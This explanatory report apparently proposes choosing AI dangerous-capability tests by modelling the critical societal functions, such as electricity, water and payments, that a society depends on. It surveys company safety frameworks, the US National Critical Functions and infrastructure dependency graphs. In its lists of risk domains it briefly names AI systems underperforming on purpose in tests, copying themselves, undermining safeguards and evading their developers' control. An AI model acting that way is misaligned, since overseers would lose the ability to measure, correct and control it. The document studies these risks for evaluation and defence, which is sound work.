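# Choosing which dangerous AI capabilities to test by modelling the functions society depends on

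## What dangerous capability evaluations test for now

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would let it or its user cause severe harm. A tester may ask a model to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it, or to explain why a laboratory procedure useful to a weapon-maker keeps failing. AI developers run most of these tests, usually before they release a model, and government institutes and independent evaluators run others. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections.

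Developers and governments cannot test for every harm a model might cause, so they work from short lists of harm domains, which are categories of threat such as chemical, biological or cyber. These lists largely determine what testers measure. Another way to choose what to test would be to start from what a society cannot do without, such as electricity, payments and clean water, and ask which AI capabilities could stop them.

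### Tests and thresholds

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) distinguishes dangerous capability evaluations, which measure only a model's abilities, from alignment evaluations, which measure its propensity to use them for harm. The paper's rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Testers therefore often switch off some of a model's protections before measuring its abilities.

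Evaluation results help show whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a developer or law requires extra safeguards. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two thresholds for each domain. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires strong safeguards before release. The "Critical" threshold concerns a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as for release, and commits to halting further development until it has specified them.

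A score rarely settles whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time measurement as a lower bound on a model's ability, because users may later find better ways to elicit it. A low score can help rule out a threshold, but a high score does not prove that the model has crossed it. OpenAI has sometimes applied the extra safeguards when it could not rule out a threshold.

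Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had the same difficulty. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessment than the company would like. By November, Anthropic had declared that a related threshold, for AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, had been met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the securities filing as saying that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on anything it had observed in current ones.

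Testers have to choose what to test because good tests are expensive. Software can run some of them automatically, but others need human raters, people who hold long conversations with the model, or outside specialists who spend weeks attacking a system. Tests can also create risks. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a dataset for measuring a dangerous skill could help somebody train another model in that skill, and that published results could spur investment in the weapons concerned. Testers also have to choose because the list of possible harms is very long. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a catalogue of 1,725 documented risks, which its compilers sorted into 24 groups.

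### The lists in force in late 2026

OpenAI works under two documents, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework. It wrote the second version of the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and was still applying that version's thresholds for cyberattack in September 2026. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would develop the framework further to bring its safeguards together across training and release and better reflect the capabilities of future models. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, covers the company's duties under European and Californian rules.

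Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July (Anthropic, 2026), and the company's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, shows the threats to which it applies the policy. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a third version of Google DeepMind's policy, which covers more domains, in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*.

In addition to these company policies, the European Union has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

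| Document | Version | Harm domains |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement. Under research: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, autonomous replication, undermining of safeguards, nuclear and radiological |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN); harmful manipulation; loss of control |
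| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy as applied in the Risk Report | Version 3.4, July 2026; report of August 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons; automation of AI research; misalignment in high-stakes settings |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3, September 2025 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | CBRN; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control; any further systemic risk that the developer identifies |
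| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight; evasion of the developer's or user's control |

Biological and chemical weapons appear in every row, and cyberattack in nearly every row. No row lists a function such as electricity or payments. Society's essential systems appear only as possible targets. For instance, OpenAI's definition of cyber offence covers large-scale attacks "including on critical systems".

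Signatories of the EU Code must assess the four named risks and identify others through a process that starts from possible harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A recital of the AI Act gives the disruption of critical sectors as an example of systemic risk. European law therefore already refers to what is threatened as well as to the threat, but it prescribes no method for ranking the sectors or tracing how a failure spreads from one to another.

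The documents also set very different thresholds for harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework follows the Californian definition and includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage or loss from a single incident. Any comparison of domains by severity therefore has to start by choosing a threshold.

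### How a domain becomes a test

Nobody can test a domain such as "cyber" directly, so testers get from the domain to a number in five steps. OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattack illustrate these steps.

1. They describe a threat scenario: who attacks, with what aim, and what damage follows. At the Critical level OpenAI has in mind a single actor who breaks into military or industrial systems.
2. They look for the bottleneck, meaning whatever stops that attacker today. For well-defended software it is scarce skill. Somebody has to discover a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, a so-called zero-day, and turn it into a working attack.
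3. They state a threshold at which a model would remove the bottleneck. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal alone.
4. They build a task that resembles the bottleneck and that a model can attempt in a closed environment.
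5. They score the attempts and judge whether the scores, together with other evidence, place the model above the threshold.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the last two steps for a model the company was preparing to release. OpenAI first tested Astra on a public benchmark that measures whether a model can build attacks from known flaws, and Astra scored 100%. A perfect score doesn't show how much further an ability extends. OpenAI also suspected contamination, meaning that the model may have seen the test material during training. The company therefore assembled a new set of 20 serious flaws in one browser component, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra succeeded far more often than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

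Specialists then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded from this that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold. The perfect benchmark score could not have supported that conclusion alone, because the benchmark supplied the flaws and the threshold requires a model to find them. The specialists' exercise came much closer to testing the bottleneck, but repeating it across dozens of domains would take a lot of specialist work.

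Each step also loses some information. The scenario concerns military or industrial systems, while the exercises used a browser and an operating system of the kind that run in homes, banks and hospitals. The result is good evidence about how hard an attack would be, but much weaker evidence about which services would stop if the attack succeeded, or for how long, because the task contained no services.

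Not every listed domain gets through all five steps, so a domain on the list may lack a test with a threshold and a score. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory and expects monitoring after release to help more than testing beforehand. It also notes that much of the relevant knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified, so nobody can fully study that threat in an open setting.

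### Where the domains came from

Early lists rested on expert judgement. Shevlane and colleagues, 21 researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, offered nine dangerous capabilities in 2023:

- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning
- AI development
- situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is under test
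- self-proliferation, meaning the ability to copy itself and acquire the resources to keep running

Most of the nine capabilities are useful for gaining influence or threatening security. Others would help a model with unintended aims to escape human oversight. Shevlane and colleagues called the list non-exhaustive and did not rank its entries. They set aside structural risks, which depend on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about risks that lie mostly outside it. They also set aside harm from models that perform important tasks badly. They said the method's limits include threats that nobody has thought of and the possibility that civilisation proves less resilient to powerful AI than people expect.

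By 2025 OpenAI had turned this kind of judgement into explicit criteria. Under the OpenAI framework a capability becomes a Tracked Category, with thresholds and regular tests, only if the risk meets five conditions:

- It is plausible, in that somebody can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- It is measurable, in that tests exist, or testers could build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
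- It is severe.
- It is net new, in that nobody could bring about the outcome at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- It is instantaneous or irremediable, in that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI's conditions cover whether a capability can feasibly be tested as well as how large the danger is. A large risk may fail them if it builds slowly or if nobody knows how to measure it. OpenAI uses its research categories for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the conditions.

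In the same revision, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. A year later, OpenAI listed manipulation again, in the document it wrote for regulators. The risk had not obviously grown, and OpenAI still regarded it as unsuited to testing before release. The clearest change was in the law, where the EU Code names harmful manipulation as one of its four risks.

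Company frameworks have also influenced legislation. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, describes them as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Companies drew up lists, legislators built on them, and companies then wrote new lists to satisfy the legislation. The documents in the table were therefore not written independently of one another, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks, including the agreement of six documents on biological weapons.

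Few developers have had a strong procedure for finding domains that the lists miss. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, and the median score for risk identification overall was 16%. The review covers written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and it predates the 2026 versions in the table.

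### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues made the largest recent attempt to rank AI risks by expert opinion, a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts rate the risks anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. This one had three monthly rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

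The experts rated 24 risks over a five-year horizon. For each risk in their own field, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this for a business-as-usual scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new AI-specific measures, and a pragmatic mitigation scenario, in which they take cost-effective ones. The experts also used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable 14 economic sectors and seven kinds of actor are to each risk, and how responsible each kind of actor is for dealing with it.

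The five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual were these.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
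| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

The order within the table means little because only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Five stayed above 10% under pragmatic mitigation, and two of those, environmental harm and inequality with unemployment, are not in the table. When every expert could name three top concerns from the full list, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, drew only 26.8%.

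These percentages record the panel's beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as calibrated frequencies. The experts specialize in AI risk and have no tested record as forecasters. Some put themselves forward for the study, and each rated severity only for risks in fields they knew, where they may be especially concerned. Forecasting tournaments have estimated a probability of 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030, but for a far larger catastrophe with 800 million deaths.

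The ranking is also difficult to use as a guide to what to test. Weapons and cyberattacks match existing harm domains well, but competition between developers and the centralisation of power are structural risks of the kind that Shevlane and colleagues left out, and no exercise that a model performs in a closed environment will measure them. "AI with dangerous capabilities" is itself the category that testers are trying to break down. The study can support a decision to take a domain seriously, but it was not designed to help testers choose between two candidate tests.

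The sector ratings come closer to showing what is threatened. The experts judged information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. They rated agriculture and manufacturing lower, with a median of 2 to 3, and Saeri and colleagues connect low ratings with limited use of AI in a sector. The rating for agriculture is a reasonable measure of how far AI reaches into farming, but it doesn't measure how many other sectors would suffer if farming stopped. The survey had no question about how trouble in one sector spreads to others.

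### Threat or threatened

Reasoning about what passes between sectors takes four more terms. The everyday examples here are constructed for illustration.

A critical function is something a society needs done continuously, such as distributing electricity or supplying drinking water. It remains the same function even if the provider or the equipment changes. The best-known catalogue of these functions is the US government's list of 55 National Critical Functions.

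One function depends on another if it works less well when the other fails. For example, the supply of medicines depends on communications because pharmacy staff cannot open electronic prescriptions without an internet connection. Dependence varies in degree, and here it is partial because the staff can still telephone the surgery and serve people slowly.

A cascade is a failure that spreads from one function to others that depend on it. For example, a power cut stops the pumps at the waterworks, the taps run dry, and a school sends its pupils home because the toilets no longer flush.

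In a common-cause failure, several functions fail at once from one shared cause, without the failure spreading from one to another. For example, a storm may bring down the power lines and flood the main road in the same hour, and restoring the power will not clear the road. The distinction matters in practice because a generator at the waterworks would have stopped the cascade before it reached the school, but would not help with a flooded road. An attack on software can cause either kind of failure. It may disable one electricity network whose customers then fail in turn, or exploit a single flaw in an operating system that a bank, a hospital and a port all use.

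Testers can start from the threat or from what is threatened. Those who start from the threat pick a harm domain, imagine an attacker and build a test around the attacker's bottleneck, as OpenAI did for Astra. Developers already use this method for their main domains. The other method is to list critical functions, work out whose failure would bring down the most others, and reason back to the AI capabilities that could cause that failure. Researchers have published separate parts of this second method, but no study has yet carried it through from a list of functions to a finished test. Both methods may lead to the same test, such as an attack on the software that controls an electricity network. Where they lead to different tests, a developer with a fixed budget and a release date has to decide which to run.

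## Choosing a list of society's critical functions

A tester who starts from what society depends on needs a list of critical functions. Governments and financial regulators have written several, though none for AI testing. The most detailed comes from the United States, where federal officials had spent much of the previous two decades trying to list physical things rather than functions.

### Why US policy moved from assets to functions

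A planner can describe a town's water supply in terms of assets, sectors or functions. An asset is a particular thing, such as a treatment plant. A sector is a group of organisations that do similar work, such as the water companies. The function is the task of supplying water, which also depends on firms outside the sector, such as those that provide electricity and chlorine. An asset list helps planners decide where to post guards, and a sector list helps them decide whom to call to a meeting, but only a function list describes what has to keep going.

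US law on critical infrastructure first focused on assets. In 2001, shortly after the attacks of 11 September, Congress defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets whose incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a background report for members of Congress, compares this approach to that of Allied bombing planners in the Second World War, who looked for the few industrial sites whose loss would bring down the enemy's war economy. The planners persistently struggled to find such sites, and the enemy's economy often absorbed the loss of the ones they did hit.

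The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had similar difficulty with its National Asset Database. The database held 160 key assets in 2003. The department began asking states and territories for nominations in 2004, and by 2006 the database had 77,069 entries, which included nuclear power plants and dams but also petting zoos and water parks. The department's inspector general found many entries whose importance was not apparent, and no assurance that the database included the truly critical assets. States also counted assets differently, with San Francisco's whole light rail system entered as one asset and New York City's subway stations entered one by one.

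Congress responded in 2007 by requiring quality controls and a separate, classified list of priority assets. That list was much shorter, with 1,404 assets in May 2021. For *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed officials at the agency that runs the list and people who work with infrastructure elsewhere. Nine of the 12 agency officials and all ten of the others questioned the list's relevance or usefulness. A federal grant formula counted the assets on the list, which gave states a reason to nominate doubtful cases, and reviewers found nominations for facilities that no longer operated.

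Even a pruned list would leave out assets that matter only in large numbers. DHS admitted an asset only if its loss would pass a threshold for deaths, economic damage, length of evacuation or harm to national security. Officials gave the auditors the example of a large transformer on the electricity grid. Losing one may not pass any threshold, since operators design the grid to cope. An attacker who exploits a weakness that many transformers share could cause regional or national damage, yet no single transformer would qualify for the list. AI testers should account for this, because a model that makes an attack easy to repeat is dangerous mainly for the number of targets, and a list of individually important assets leaves most of those targets out.

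Sectors are easier to count than functions, and the federal government recognises 16 of them, but many tasks cross sector boundaries. GAO reported that ten sectors provide public safety, 14 manage hazardous materials and all 16 protect sensitive information. Studying hazardous materials sector by sector would mean doing much of the work 14 times.

Federal policy moved towards functions in 2013, when a presidential directive emphasised keeping services running through any hazard. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress set up within DHS in 2018, then wrote a list of functions. Its fact sheet, *Decompositions of National Critical Functions*, explains that risk managers had focused on assets instead of identifying cascading effects and dependence across infrastructure. But in 2024 a presidential memorandum told CISA to identify individual organisations whose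 disruption could cause cascading harm to the nation, and the Congressional Research Service describes federal practice as a mixture of the two approaches.

### The National Critical Functions

CISA (2019) released the National Critical Functions on 30 April. It defined them as government or private-sector functions whose "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would debilitate the country's security, its economy, or public health or safety. The wording closely follows the 2001 law, but it replaces systems and assets with functions and adds corruption as a kind of failure. For example, a payment system that kept running but credited money to the wrong accounts would have failed under the 2019 definition, even though nobody had destroyed anything.

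CISA sorted the 55 functions into four groups.

| Group | Functions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Connect | 9 | Provide internet routing, access and connection services; provide positioning, navigation and timing services |
| Distribute | 9 | Transmit electricity; distribute electricity; transport materials by pipeline; maintain supply chains |
| Manage | 24 | Conduct elections; maintain access to medical records; provide medical care; manage wastewater; provide payment, clearing and settlement services |
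| Supply | 13 | Generate electricity; supply water; produce chemicals |

The entries vary widely in breadth. "Operate government" is one function and so is "provide cable access network services". CISA divided electricity into generation, transmission and distribution, but kept water supply as one function. It also divided access to communications by technology, with separate functions for cable, satellite, wireless, wireline and radio broadcast networks. That fits poorly with the idea that a function stays the same whatever equipment performs it. These divisions can also distort a ranking of dangers by the number of functions affected, since an attack on communications could count five times and an attack on water only once.

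A function such as "supply water" is too broad to analyse whole, so CISA breaks each one down in a process it calls functional decomposition. Analysts first divide the function into subfunctions, such as treating water. They then identify the systems that carry out each subfunction, such as public water systems, and finally the assets those systems rely on, such as treatment plants. Because each asset is linked to the task it serves, a planner can see why a treatment plant is included, which was not possible with the petting zoos.

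Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories helped develop a standard method for breaking down the functions. Weinstock describes in *Generation and Application of NCF Data Network Layers for Risk Analysis* how the team developed the method on eight of the Connect functions and concluded that it would apply to all four groups. The upper levels of a breakdown do not require a specialist, which makes the method quick to apply and update. However, this means that the work of a waterworks, for example, may be divided up by someone with no experience of one. CISA consulted industry and other federal agencies, and was still checking the results with them in late 2021.

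*Status Update on the National Critical Functions* (Kolasky, 2021) reports that the agency had by then identified 294 primary subfunctions and 1,059 secondary ones. It had divided many functions further, bringing the total to 3,319 subfunctions at all levels. Another published figure is more than 3,500 nodes. The two figures probably count slightly different things at different times. A node is any point in the resulting tree, so a count of nodes would include the 55 functions themselves, which brings 3,319 up to 3,374. Later additions could explain the remaining difference of at least 126, since the work was continuing. Both totals mostly reflect how finely the analysts had divided the functions.

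Kolasky, who then led the CISA centre responsible for the functions, set out several uses for them. One, close to what an AI tester wants to know, is to assess how an emerging technology will change the risk to the functions and which of them are most at risk. CISA was asking this about 5G networks and about encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Kolasky also suggested starting from an outcome the country could not tolerate and working back to the threats and weaknesses that might produce it. For electricity distribution, that outcome might be 100,000 customers without power for more than 48 hours, or more than $500 million in lost business. The definition of the functions gives no such threshold for "debilitating", and adding one would help analysts apply the word consistently.

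CISA also used the list in emergencies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it used the list to advise on which workers were essential. In May 2021, after a cyberattack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, it used the list to assess which other functions would suffer if the pipeline stayed shut.

### Other lists and other tests of criticality

European, Norwegian and financial authorities wrote their lists for different purposes, and the purpose shows in what each one counts as critical.

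The European Union's Critical Entities Resilience Directive, adopted in 2022, defines an essential service as one that is crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. It covers 11 sectors, from energy and drinking water to space and food. Member states had until July 2026 to identify the organisations that provide these services and must therefore meet the directive's legal requirements. When states judge how disruptive an incident at one organisation would be, they have to consider the number of users, the duration and area of the effects, the availability of alternatives, and how far other sectors depend on the service. They have to find their own way of measuring that dependence.

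Norway's Directorate for Civil Protection published a list of 14 vital societal functions in 2016 to guide preparedness planning. They include power supply, water and sewerage, financial services, health care, transport and satellite-based services. The directorate considers a function critical if losing it for seven days or less would endanger the population's safety. The American definition has no time limit, so the US list includes "educate and train" and "research and development", which the Norwegian list omits. A country could suspend either for a week without endangering anyone's life.

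After the 2008 crisis, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, worked on a narrower problem: how to close a failing bank without stopping the services that other people needed from it. Under its 2013 guidance, regulators first ask what would happen to customers, markets and public confidence if a function suddenly stopped, and then whether other providers could take it over in time and at reasonable cost. They consider whether the particular bank matters to the function only after answering those questions. The guidance gives five groups of activities as examples: taking deposits, lending, payments and settlement, wholesale funding, and capital markets.

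| List | Purpose | Size | Test of criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Critical Functions | Comparing risks across sectors | 55 functions | Failure would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety |
| EU Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Deciding which organisations have legal duties | Essential services in 11 sectors | The service is crucial to society, the economy, health and safety, or the environment |
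| Norwegian vital societal functions | Planning for emergencies | 14 functions | Society cannot go without it for up to seven days and keep the population safe |
| Financial Stability Board guidance | Closing a failing bank safely | Five groups of activities | Sudden stoppage would do serious harm, and nobody else could take over in time |

A hypothetical case shows how these tests differ. Suppose a large bank's card payments stop on a Friday evening. Under the American definition, payments are critical, so the analysis starts there. A regulator using the Financial Stability Board's test would ask whether the bank's customers could pay with cash or another bank's card until Monday. If they could, the bank's card service might not be critical. The system that all the banks use to settle their debts to one another would be critical, because no bank has an alternative to it.

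Of the four lists, the National Critical Functions are the best starting point for choosing AI tests. They cover all of society at a roughly workable level of detail, and CISA has already broken them down. The other lists are more useful for their tests of whether a function is critical. A developer can ask of each American function how soon its loss would endanger people and how quickly someone else could take over. Timing matters because OpenAI, for example, gives a capability its own thresholds and regular tests only if the harm would be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Disrupting a function that can stop for a month without much trouble is unlikely to cause such harm.

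### The standing of the US list in 2026

The people the functions were meant to help did not widely adopt them. GAO asked 25 federal and other infrastructure stakeholders about the framework. Seven knew of it and supported it, but most said they were uninvolved with it, unaware of it or unclear about its goals. They did not see how it related to setting priorities or where their own organisation fitted into it. Homeland security officials in one state had attended presentations on risk modelling that they found too complicated to use. Even within CISA, five of the six regional cybersecurity advisers GAO interviewed were not using the functions or did not understand how they would affect the organisations they advised.

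CISA replied that it had meant the framework for national analysis at headquarters, and that people with local duties were the least likely to know of it. This answers some of the criticism. An AI developer comparing functions across a whole country is closer to the headquarters analyst than to the manager of a waterworks, so low take-up in the regions does not count heavily against the list for this purpose. A more serious complaint came from staff in one CISA region, who pointed out that the agency had set no priorities among the 55 functions, which made everything equally critical. Kolasky's paper describes a risk register for comparing the functions, but the published list gives a tester no basis for choosing which to look at first.

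GAO recommended that CISA involve stakeholders in developing the framework and write down its goals and strategies, and DHS agreed. Three years later, under a new administration, the White House issued *Executive Order 14239* (2025). Signed in March, the order describes federal preparedness as organised through "overlapping and overbroad" functions and names six sets of them, including the National Critical Functions, the Emergency Support Functions and the Community Lifelines.

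The complaint is largely about communication. The order gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a year to propose changes that would help state and local governments and individuals understand the federal role. GAO's interviewees had wanted something similar. The order did not abolish any of the six. The deadline passed in March 2026, and no proposal has become public.

The same order called for a national strategy within 90 days. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) appeared in June, about a year late. It has four domains: national security, the economy, public health and safety, and national infrastructure. The first three are the interests named in CISA's definition of a critical function, so the strategy groups its aims mostly by what a failure would harm rather than by the task that fails. Some aims do concern particular functions; the economic part, for instance,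 calls for preserving payments and liquidity during a disruption. But the strategy never mentions the National Critical Functions and offers no list in their place. It relies instead on a National Risk Register, which the executive order described as a way to quantify risks to infrastructure. The register could give testers some of the numbers that the functions list lacks, if the government publishes it.

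CISA has also shifted its emphasis. According to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, acting director Nick Andersen told a conference that the agency was moving away from broad sectors and towards the "crown jewels", meaning the specific systems whose disruption would do the most damage. In October 2026 the agency released a strategy for the period to 2030, under which it intends to analyse infrastructure data to identify priorities and direct resources to where they will have the greatest effect (Pogorelec 2026, *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical infrastructure*). Focusing on specific systems is partly a return to assets. It may suit an agency that has to decide which operators to help first, but somebody still has to judge which services matter most before they can identify the systems those services depend on.

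There is no public sign that the government has revised or withdrawn the list of 55. The original press release now carries an archive notice, but this applies to the release, not the functions. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the list as a framework that CISA uses to analyse how infrastructure systems depend on one another. A developer can therefore use the list, but the government may not keep it up to date.

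### What a user has to decide

A developer who adopts one of these lists has to decide how much of the world it should cover. The National Critical Functions concern harm to the United States, but AI companies release models in many countries. A purely national list would also miss foreign production that the country relies on, and Kolasky counted foreign dependence among the weaknesses that can put a function at risk. Nobody has published an equally detailed list for the world. The practical course is to start from the American list and compare it with the lists of other places where the model will be available.

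Dropping functions from the list because they look local would be a mistake. CISA judged nearly 40% of the functions to be local, meaning that a disruption would not necessarily spread to a larger area. Kolasky gave the example of drinking-water plants with poor cybersecurity. An incident at one plant may affect one town, but if plants across the country have the same weakness, the vulnerability is national. A capable AI model could help an attacker hit one town's plant after another, so a local function may still deserve a test.

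A more detailed list takes much more work to model. Checking whether each function depends on each of the others means answering 2,970 questions for the 55 functions and about 11 million for all 3,319 subfunctions. The shorter list is manageable but may combine tasks that fail in quite different ways. Under "supply water", for example, a fault in treatment can poison people, while a failed pump leaves them without water. A sensible compromise is to start with the 55 functions and break down only those that look important. The modeller should then check whether splitting or merging entries changes the ranking of the functions. If it does, the ranking depends on how the list is divided and is a poor guide to what to test.

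Access to data limits the choice further. The names of the 55 functions are public, but the government's list of priority assets is classified. In 2025 DHS also closed HIFLD Open, which gave researchers and communities public data on infrastructure. A developer can work from public material, which lets outsiders check the result, or seek a government partner with access to better data, in which case few people will be able to check it. A published ranking of the functions whose failure would do the most damage would also be useful to an attacker. A developer could publish the list and the method but share detailed findings about particular systems only within a smaller group.

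Omissions from a list are hard to see, but comparing it with other lists reveals some of them. The Norwegian list has an entry for nature and the environment, and the European definition of an essential service mentions the environment, but none of the 55 American functions is devoted to it. Finland's 2017 security strategy counts the population's psychological resilience among seven vital functions. The United States has no equivalent, and the 2025 order excluded what it called "cognitive infrastructure" from its review of infrastructure policy. Such differences give the user specific entries to accept or reject. They do not prove that a list without the entry is wrong, since governments disagree about what the state should look after.

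Comparing lists will not reveal a function that they all omit. CISA identified its functions by asking a broad range of stakeholders, who could have missed a task that no organisation regards as its own. A broad entry can also hide newer services. If hospitals or banks come to rely on one company's AI model for their daily work, losing it could stop them even while every data centre is still running. On the 2019 list, that failure would presumably come under "provide information technology products and services", together with nearly everything else that runs on a computer. Andersen rejected calls from some industries to treat AI itself as critical infrastructure, arguing that it depends on things such as data centres and communications networks, which probably are critical. The same reasoning would remove payments from the list, because they also depend on data centres and networks. A user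 who suspects a gap can follow an ordinary week in a hospital or a bank, write down every outside service that the staff would miss within a day, and look for each one on the list.

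## Modelling which functions depend on which

A list of critical functions identifies what a society needs, but testers also need a model of how those functions depend on each other to work out how the failure of one would affect the others. Researchers have built several kinds of model, which differ mainly in whether they include only which functions are linked or also how strong each link is and how fast it acts.

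### Four kinds of dependence

*Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) distinguishes four ways infrastructures can depend on one another. A Penn State World Campus course on health care systems reproduces the paper's definitions and examples.

- Physical: one infrastructure uses the material output of another. A railway brings coal to a power station, and the power station supplies the railway.
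- Cyber: an infrastructure needs information that computers and networks carry. Computerised control systems run electricity grids and manage the flow of railcars.
- Geographic: a local event can damage several infrastructures because they are close together. A power line and a fibre-optic cable may hang under the same bridge.
- Logical: the link is of some other kind, often a human decision. When petrol is cheap, more holidaymakers drive and the roads fill up.

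Damage to the bridge that cuts both the power line and the cable is a common-cause failure. The power line still works when only the cable fails, so an analyst who recorded one line as depending on the other would predict a cascade that cannot happen. None of the four kinds clearly covers a bank and a hospital that run the same operating system, so an analyst has to record shared software separately.

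Cyber dependence exposes a function to false information as well as to the loss of information. Haimes, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *Risk Analysis in Interdependent Infrastructures*, describe the 1999 rupture of the Olympic Pipeline in Washington State, which spilled 277,000 gallons of gasoline and closed the line for more than a year. Federal investigators linked the accident to a control system that responded slowly or not at all. Haimes and colleagues add that an attacker could manipulate the measurements such a system relies on, and that operators would struggle to notice false values that stayed within the normal range.

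Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, found that assessments rarely include logical dependence and tend to put it in a catch-all category of "human factors". Modelling it would take data on budgets, staffing, procedures and management decisions, which engineers do not normally collect. Leaving it out matters for AI testing because one of the risks in the EU Code of Practice, harmful manipulation, works through people's decisions. A false rumour about one bank, for example, could lead customers to empty their accounts at several others. A model with only physical and cyber links would not show this cascade, because every computer and cable would still be working.

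### CISA's graph of the functions

CISA and Sandia record dependence as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a function or subfunction. If function B depends on function A, the arrow points from A to B (Reinhardt, Secor and colleagues, 2022, *A Risk Assessment and Reduction Approach for National Critical Infrastructure*). An analyst follows the arrows forwards from A to see what would suffer if A failed, and backwards from B to see what B needs. Arrows also run from each subfunction to the function it serves. Arrows can have different types, including one for shared components, which analysts can use to record the operating system that the bank and the hospital share.

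The team tested the graph on the function "Transport Materials by Pipeline". They had chosen their scenario, a cyberattack on the Colonial Pipeline, before the real attack of May 2021. They divided the function into 91 subfunctions and found 18 functions that depend on it directly. By following the arrows further, they reached all 55 functions within three links. For example, managing wastewater depends on stored fuel, and stored fuel depends on pipelines. Pipelines themselves depend on 33 functions.

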